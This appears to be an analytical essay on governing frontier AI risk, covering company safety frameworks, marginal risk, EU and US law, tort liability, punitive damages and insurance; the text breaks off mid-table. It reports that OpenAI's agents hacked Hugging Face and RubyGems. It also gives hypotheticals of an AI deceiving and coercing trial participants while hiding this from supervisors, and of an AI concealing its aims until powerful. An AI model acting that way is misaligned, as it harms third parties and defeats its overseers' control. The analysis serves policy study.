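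The company then tests whether the system would give these people significant help. If so, it blocks dangerous answers with filters, exempts trusted users from the filters, rewards people who find ways around the filters, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. Next it assesses the remaining risk against a criterion. For known weapons, Anthropic requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Finally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the assessment and the plans that depend on it. They normally inform the board and the company's independent trust afterwards.

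Anthropic considers benefits near the end of its risk assessment. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it promises to explain whether and why the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement, and the people exposed to the risk have no part in it. The policy doesn't explain how to compare a cure for a disease with a chance of mass death. The reports also don't appear with each new model, so customers may be using a system before outsiders can read the full case for it.

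Assessments of the remaining risk often use words instead of numbers. Two of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are that severe hidden misalignment (harmful goals or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend and have not found) is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60% could conclude that the remaining risk is as high as 2% (5% × 40%). A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 80% would get 0.2% (1% × 20%). The 1% cut-off for the example release lies between these two results.

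In established risk management, an organisation decides during planning how much risk is acceptable, before it measures anything. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) identify unsolved problems for AI at every stage of the process, including how to set criteria and how to determine whether a risk is acceptable. They warn that some new AI safety practices may undermine established ones.

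AI companies sometimes change a criterion as their models approach it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the limits in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Early rules need correcting because the people who wrote them had never seen the systems the rules would apply to, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision improves a rule or only makes it more convenient for the company.

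### Three companies' rules

The table compares Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). OpenAI has been rewriting its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When is the risk acceptable? | When the company judges that benefits justify it | When safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | When the company approves a safety case for each critical capability the model has |
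| Can benefits offset risk? | Yes, explicitly | No separate test | No separate test |
| What if a rival goes first? | The company may argue that its own models add little risk | The company may lower its safeguards under certain conditions | The company notes that its safeguards protect society only if others adopt similar ones |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

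None of the three uses a probability as its main criterion. The terms "sufficiently" and "strong argument" leave most of the decision to whoever applies them. OpenAI defines the severity of harm of concern, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not how likely such harm can be before the risk is unacceptable.

OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it adjust its safeguards only if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protects people better than the rival does. These conditions would prevent an open race to the bottom but not a slower one, because each company could stay slightly safer than its worst competitor while that competitor became less safe.

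### Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was stricter. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. However, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

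Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy on 24 February. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that this is a collective action problem, because if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

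What remains of the pledge depends on competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has or soon will have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
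| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, available to Anthropic at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is a likely situation. Strong evidence about every competitor is also hard to get. If each of five rivals independently had a 90% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, there would be only a 59% chance that all five could.

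The blogger thezvi argued that the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions (thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Defenders answer that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not follow. Both sides are right about what the policy said. But an unconditional promise would have been more useful to the public, because rivals, employees and regulators could have relied on it without first agreeing on what everyone else was doing.

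Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the rate of progress. The second condition is demanding because gains compound. If computing power triples and efficiency improves threefold in a normal year, progress is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would have to bring an 81-fold improvement.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* also describes the filing. On 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. METR, which reviewed the unredacted August report,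 calculated that Anthropic's figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, just short of the required doubling. METR found it plausible that the company had met the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not. No safety decision should depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, so Anthropic was sensible to act on a forecast. However, outsiders cannot check that forecast because Anthropic withheld some of the evidence to avoid helping its competitors.

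Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may also hold back when its policy doesn't require it. It did so at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety work keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident had prompted the delay, so the delay is better evidence of caution than a pause to repair a known fault. However, Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time.

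### Marginal risk

The clauses about rivals depend on a release's marginal risk. Anthropic's version allows it to argue that its models are relatively safe given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

Suppose ten firms each want to release a similar system. Together, the systems have a 98% chance of bringing society $1 trillion and a 2% chance of costing it $99 trillion. The expected net loss is $1 trillion, so society should refuse. No firm would have accepted the full 2% risk by itself, but each adds only 0.2 percentage points. If every firm is willing to add up to 0.5 points of risk, all ten releases go ahead.

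The firms could avoid this mistake by comparing the added risk with the added benefit. Each system adds about $100 billion in gains and about $200 billion in expected losses, so a firm that counted everyone's losses would refuse to deploy its system.

That comparison doesn't help if a single system is enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose terrorists need help from only one of the ten systems, so the risk is 2% whether one firm releases its system or all ten do. Each firm that expects the others to go ahead can truthfully claim that its own release adds no risk, even though the risk would be zero if all ten held back. A regulator can keep this risk from being overlooked by assessing the ten releases together.

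Risk can also rise gradually if the baseline moves. If each release is allowed to raise the existing risk by 10%, and the next firm starts from the new level, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 and 25 releases by almost 11.

Baselines differ even within one company's rules. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, but its analysis of marginal risk takes account of the systems rivals have now. A model that helps a weapon-maker no more than a 2025 model does could therefore be dangerous by the older baselines and almost harmless by the current one.

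Marginal risk is still the right measure when the existing danger cannot be undone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people keep their copies, and withholding an equally capable model gives up its benefits without making anyone safer. A release can even reduce the total risk if defenders use the system to repair weaknesses that attackers could already find with older systems. A rival's planned release is different because the rival may still change its mind, perhaps in response to the company's own decision. This is why Koessler and colleagues would not count rivals' future systems as part of the baseline.

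Anthropic has put some checks on the marginal risk argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, and the company must describe its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These checks make the reasoning easier to criticise. But Anthropic may also count its ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit of staying at the frontier. That benefit may be real, but few companies can impartially judge how much their own success benefits the world.

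### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model at the High level removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. A model at the Critical level could, for example, find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

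In August 2026, OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model might be at the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The controls included isolation from outside networks and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said people could not continue their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The monitoring increased the computing needed for the work by about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

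On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began giving selected organisations a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, with paying ChatGPT users to follow.

In effect, OpenAI weighed benefits against risks by deciding who would get which version. The testers could use the full capabilities to find weaknesses before attackers did, and everyone else could use the model for ordinary work. This is better than releasing everything or nothing, because most customers have little use for the most dangerous capabilities.

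OpenAI's framework does not require the company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or the model's value to society, so applying it cannot show whether the expected benefits were larger than the expected harm. The same test applies to a model that cures diseases and one that writes advertisements. The tracked dangers are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, which leaves out lost jobs and the pressure a release puts on rivals to hurry. OpenAI may have considered all of these factors privately, but the public cannot tell how much weight it gave them.

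The decision also depended on the public version continuing to refuse advanced cyber requests. OpenAI would need other protections if users bypassed the refusals or someone stole the model's weights. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate layers of protection for research, internal use and public release.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers large enough to affect the EU's market or society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

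Under the Code, a company must explain in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally divides the risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, though it may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. It must define at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. Suppose a company decides that a model becomes unacceptable once it raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by 10 percentage points. If its tests could be wrong by 3 points, it should treat a measured increase of 7 points as the limit.

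The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess it again. However, the company proposes the tiers and the margin itself. The European Commission can question a weak choice, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains their thresholds, their safeguards and how they review both before deployment. The law specifies the size of a catastrophic harm but sets no limit on its probability.

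SB 53 also has its own version of marginal risk. The law excludes risks from information a model provides if the public can already find substantially the same information from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't justify a risk by pointing to a rival's model, so the baseline doesn't shift when rivals release new models, as it can under the companies' clauses.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a millionth of the gain in the example release. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because the law holds them to whatever they write. Anthropic covers such legal requirements in documents separate from its main policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, says its compliance framework is weaker than that policy and has no binding rules for models used inside the company (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).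 If he is right, the promises a court can enforce are weaker than the ones Anthropic advertises.

New York came closer to setting a standard. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor's amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

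| Rule | Who chooses the acceptable level? | Must the company hold back a model above it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, subject to review by the Commission | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Only if its own framework requires it |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Ultimately the courts, under the word "unreasonable" | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended | The company | Only if its own framework requires it |

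The word "unreasonable" is vague, but it would have let someone outside the company decide whether the benefits of a release justified its risk. A fixed numerical limit on risk would have been easier to apply, but only if the risk could be estimated reliably, which nobody can do yet.

### The White House accord and later proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could discover that a company ignores its own rules, but the accord would not let the auditor replace a lax rule with a stricter one.

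Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed principles for a law. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable. Companies would also have to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Another of his proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. During that time, it will not use a newly trained model for research into the next one's capabilities. The trial is probably shorter because Anthropic thinks it can't wait longer while its rivals don't wait at all.

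Amodei rejects the idea that AI is like a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei is clearly right that precautions matter, but releasing a model after taking them is still a gamble on the remaining risk, and someone has to decide whether that risk is too high.

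How easily a regulator could block a release would depend on the details of the law. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Calvin argued that, despite some good provisions, it would have made it extremely hard for the government to block a model. A power to block unacceptable releases would change little if officials first had to prove that a catastrophe was likely. Even a 2% risk would be too high for the example release, but no regulator could meet that standard by showing a 2% risk.

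## Liability as payment after the harm

A regulator can stop a dangerous release in advance, but courts usually act later, by making a company pay for harm it has caused. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, so a company that expects to lose such a lawsuit has a reason to take care beforehand.

Suppose a new AI system has a 2% chance of doing $500 million of damage to other businesses. If the developer would have to pay in full, its expected damages are $10 million. A $3 million test that halved the risk would reduce those expected damages by $5 million, so the developer would run it. It would not run a $6 million test with the same effect, and skipping that test would also be better for society, because the test would cost more than the expected harm it prevented.

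Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that economists can prove liability leads to the right amount of care only under ideal conditions, where companies are rational and well informed and courts work properly. Trout finds that AI developers fall short of these conditions in several ways, including by being overconfident and racing for market share.

### Negligence and strict liability

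Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. American courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals, and to some defective products, but they have not settled whether AI software is a product.

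If courts knew exactly how much care was reasonable, both rules would lead to the same precautions. Courts are far from knowing this, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, analyses the case in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* (2026). If an employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired and trained that person carefully. But the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless. Its best argument would be that OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test. Weil thinks this may have been reasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the value of testing a less restricted model.

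Negligence liability deters less when fault is hard to prove. Suppose a $6 million precaution would lower a system's expected harm from $20 million to $10 million. If victims could prove carelessness only a quarter of the time, a developer that skipped the precaution would expect to pay $5 million in damages, which is less than the precaution costs. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected damages by $10 million, so the developer would take it.

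Negligence also does little to discourage releases that are dangerous despite every reasonable precaution. Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that current US law does not count refraining from building or deploying a system as a reasonable precaution. The next table shows a developer that has taken all reasonable care and would earn $100 million from a release, but the release would cause an expected $200 million of harm to others. The last column adds $500 million of benefits for people who pay nothing for them.

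| | No wider benefits | $500 million of wider benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net value to society | −$100 million | +$400 million |
| Developer under negligence | Releases | Releases |
| Developer under strict liability | Holds back | Holds back |

Each rule gives the wrong result in one of the two cases. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it can take wider benefits into account. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks for free. That is better in principle, but it works only if governments can identify the benefits and are willing to pay for them.

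Ramakrishnan would solve the problem of proof within negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. He would also let people sue over more kinds of harm. At present, a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent may have no negligence claim, even if the developer was careless, because the law rarely covers purely financial losses.

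Strict liability could leave potential victims worse off. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it would duplicate much of the insurance people already have, and that the extra cost could exceed the benefit of greater safety. This objection is more persuasive for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, which ordinary policies could not pay for.

### Where damages fall short

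Neither rule makes a firm take account of damages it cannot pay. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair or bad for society, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

Victims may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but did not identify the model responsible. It learned that OpenAI's models were involved only because OpenAI came forward. In May 2026, another attack hit RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. Someone who loses money to AI-assisted fraud may never learn that AI was involved.

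If victims can trace only a fifth of the harm to a developer, the developer pays for only that fifth. Courts can partly correct this with punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. Total damages of five times the harm in each successful case would restore the developer's full incentive to prevent harm, provided the court knew how much harm went untraced.

Higher damages do not help when harm results from a chain of actions by several companies. In an example from Weil, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases a harmful system. He concedes that no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. A victim who wins a case at home may also be unable to collect from a developer abroad. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers questions of compensation and responsibility for cross-border AI harm underdeveloped.

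A developer may also avoid liability when someone else misuses its system. US courts usually excuse a defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable, but AI companies would struggle to argue this because they regularly warn about misuse. However, van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, so different states may treat AI developers differently. Speakers at an October 2026 event warned that the case is even harder if several people have modified a published model before someone uses it to cause harm (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

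Lawsuits can also take years or decades, and most end in settlements that set no precedent. A developer could release many new models before a court ruled on the first.

After human extinction, there would be no court to award damages. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could collect damages. If he is right, a developer that paid in full for every smaller accident would still bear only a small part of the risk it creates.

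### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system that runs a clinical trial has trouble recruiting patients, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

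The aim is for the developer to expect to pay as much as the harm it expects to cause. Because it pays only if the smaller accident happens, the charge has to be larger when that accident is unlikely:

charge per accident = (probability of the catastrophe × its harm) / probability of the smaller accident

Weil's example does not divide the expected harm by the probability that the trial goes wrong. If that probability were only 10%, a $2 billion charge would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm. With the division, the charge would be $20 billion. Without it, the developer could also halve its expected bill by making such accidents half as likely, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

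His general formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for, CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for. The formula achieves Weil's aim only if the court calculates CT as it stood before the accident, because doing so includes the division by the accident's probability. Weil also suggests using the harm the system has actually done, which leaves the division out.

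The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and zero if they have no effect on that risk. EA is the average elasticity over all the injuries. Suppose half the compensable harm comes from an AI deceiving people, with an elasticity of 1, and half from ordinary software crashes, with an elasticity of zero. EA is then 0.5, so deception victims receive twice the standard share of punitive damages and crash victims receive none. The developer therefore gains most by preventing deception.

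At $10 million per life, the extinction of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. The table gives the charge per accident for different risks.

| Risk of extinction | Expected harm | Charge if the smaller accident has a 1% chance | Charge if it has a 10% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | $8 trillion | $800 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $80 billion | $8 billion |
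| 1 in a billion | $80 million | $8 billion | $800 million |

Several firms could pay $8 billion, but none could pay $8 trillion. If the smaller accident had a 1% chance of happening, Anthropic's roughly $237 billion in cash, investments and new funding would cover the charge for an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 34 million.

A charge that is too large to pay can still deter. A firm worth $1 trillion would otherwise have an expected loss of only $1 million from a one-in-a-million extinction risk. The charge gives it a 1% chance of losing everything, which raises the expected loss 10,000-fold to $10 billion, though this is still only an eighth of the $80 billion in expected harm. Halving the extinction risk would lower the charge from $8 trillion to $4 trillion, which would still bankrupt the firm. The firm would benefit only once the risk fell below 1 in 8 million, because the charge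 would then be less than the firm is worth.

If the smaller accident also has a 1% chance of happening, the charge would be $99 trillion, as much as the catastrophe would cost, so the scheme does not help with the example release. Weil's proposal works best when the catastrophe is very unlikely and warning accidents are common.

### Objections to the proposal

Courts would have to guess the probability of a catastrophe. An estimate of one in a million would produce a charge 1,000 times larger than an estimate of one in a billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than that. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. His more detailed proposal limits this advantage, because it bases the charge on what a reasonable person would have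 estimated before the release. Experts could use the accident to identify which dangers to examine, but they could not treat the fact that it happened as a reason to raise their estimates.

He suggests that testers estimate the chance that a system could cause a particular catastrophe, then the chance that it would do so if it could. A 1% chance of the first and a 0.1% chance of the second would give a risk of 1 in 100,000. Adding up the risks they estimated would give a minimum, since they might have missed others. Neither estimate would be precise today, but even a rough minimum could justify a charge well above ordinary damages.

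A developer might respond by avoiding such estimates. Ramakrishnan worries that liability in general discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, and Weil's charge would increase the amount they could owe. A developer whose staff had estimated a risk at one in a million could face an $8 trillion claim, while one that had never investigated might persuade a jury that the risk was one in a billion. Weil partly addresses this by also counting what a developer should have known, but a jury would find it harder to establish what an investigation would have revealed. Legislators could instead require companies to investigate, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest for ordinary liability.

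Existing law is another obstacle. US courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation. The $20 million in the clinical trial is 200 times each participant's loss. Weil also knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never occurred. He thinks state courts could change these rules but legislatures are more likely to. A statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it might not make high multiples possible, because the courts' reluctance comes partly from the constitutional right to due process.

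The most serious problem is that a catastrophe may come without warning. An AI system that hid its aims until it was powerful enough to act on them would cause no smaller accident first, so its developer would face no liability before the catastrophe. Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts both as limits, though he sees no strong reason to expect either. His use of elasticities reduces the second problem but not the first. For companies that expect few smaller accidents or underestimate the danger, he would add compulsory insurance, so that they pay for the risk in advance.

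The charge could also prevent beneficial releases. If the example release had a 0.2% risk, society would expect a net gain of about $800 billion. A developer that kept a tenth of the gross gain would expect to earn about $100 billion but owe $198 billion in damages, so it would refuse to release the system. Weil answers that the threat of liability mostly leads developers to make systems safer if they can do so without losing many of the benefits. It is still unclear how often that is possible with AI.

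The proposal is also an odd form of compensation, because each trial participant would receive $20 million while the billions of people exposed to the catastrophe would get nothing. The deterrent would be just as strong if the money went to a public fund, and some US states already take a share of punitive damages.

### The law in late 2026

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue OpenAI, but the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did so on 29 September 2026, as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI called the lawsuit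 "completely without merit".

LASST was not hacked, as far as it knows, but it says the incident harmed it by diverting its resources to educating regulators and the public (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). A court may decide that this harm does not entitle it to sue. The group is asking for an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, so even if it won, the case would do little to establish what damages a developer owes. The California law removes one defence, but a victim who sues for negligence still has to prove carelessness.

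Earlier lawsuits mostly concern chatbots. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a case against Character Technologies over harm to a teenager. By January 2026, the company and Google had agreed to settle it and four related cases, so these cases will not establish how much care a developer owes.

Several proposals in Congress would expand liability for AI harms. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers over defects (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*). The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026, would create civil and criminal liability for those who build or run agents that hack other systems. That month, a House Democrat also circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026,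 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

None of these bills had become law by early December, and unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers but not the White House, so the outcome is uncertain. State bills in Rhode Island and New York come closest to Weil's view. Under these bills, a developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if its AI system did something for which a person could be sued and no user or intermediary had intended it or been careless.

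Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give them immunity from some lawsuits over errors in AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if they published specified information about their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such conditional protection reduces the incentive to do more than the conditions require. Congress could also override state law. A Senate draft from September 2026 combines a federal duty of care with a clause overriding state law, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The effect on victims would depend on whether the final text kept their right to sue under state law.

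Companies can shift some liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can determine whether the provider or its customer bears a loss, but they do not bind third parties harmed by the system.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have still required claimants to prove fault but made it easier to link that fault to the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively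 difficult.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It covers death, injury and damage to personal property or data, and it abolishes an option that let countries cap a producer's total liability at €70 million or more. In most cases, however, a developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. If an AI system had dangerous aims that no existing test could detect, its developer might not have to pay.

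## What private insurance can and cannot cover

Weil would add compulsory insurance to liability. The insurance could pay damages that a developer can't, up to the policy's limit, but only if insurers are willing to sell the cover.

### Six conditions for insuring a risk

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, listed the conditions a risk should meet before private companies insure it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces his list to six conditions and applies them to AI. The first two columns of results below come from that paper, and the last applies the same conditions to a catastrophe.

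| Condition | False answers from a chatbot | One faulty model used by many clients | AI catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The loss is random | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Clients' losses are independent | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The premium suits both insurer and client | Met | Not met | Not met |
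| Clients don't cause the loss deliberately or through carelessness | Met | Met | Partly met |

A catastrophe could be an accident, or it could result from someone using an AI system to build a weapon. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a July report on how to build an AI insurance market, warns that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, as they have with cyberattacks. A developer may also know about a danger and release the system anyway.

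Insurers normally estimate a risk from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. Even ordinary AI losses vary enormously. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors over copyright. It also describes an October 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, which found that generative AI clearly fails several of Berliner's conditions for insurability, including the limit on the largest loss and the requirement that insurers know roughly as much about the risk as their clients do.

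An insurer can always limit its loss by writing a maximum payment into the policy. This makes the risk insurable, but the developer bears any loss above the maximum, and the victims bear whatever the developer cannot pay.

### Why correlation matters more than size

Suppose an insurer sells a developer a $10 billion policy, and the chance of a loss is 0.1% a year. The expected loss is $10 million a year. But the insurer has to be able to pay $10 billion in any year, and if it can't use the same capital to back other policies, it must hold the full amount for this one. If capital costs 8% a year, this adds $800 million, and the annual premium comes to $810 million before administrative costs.

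If the insurer sells 100 such policies on unrelated risks, more than two losses would occur in only about one year in 6,600, so $20 billion of capital is enough in almost every year. That is $200 million per policy, which costs $16 million a year to hold. If all 100 clients instead rely on the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer needs $1 trillion.

| $10 billion policies sold | Capital per policy | Yearly premium per policy |
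| --- | --- | --- |
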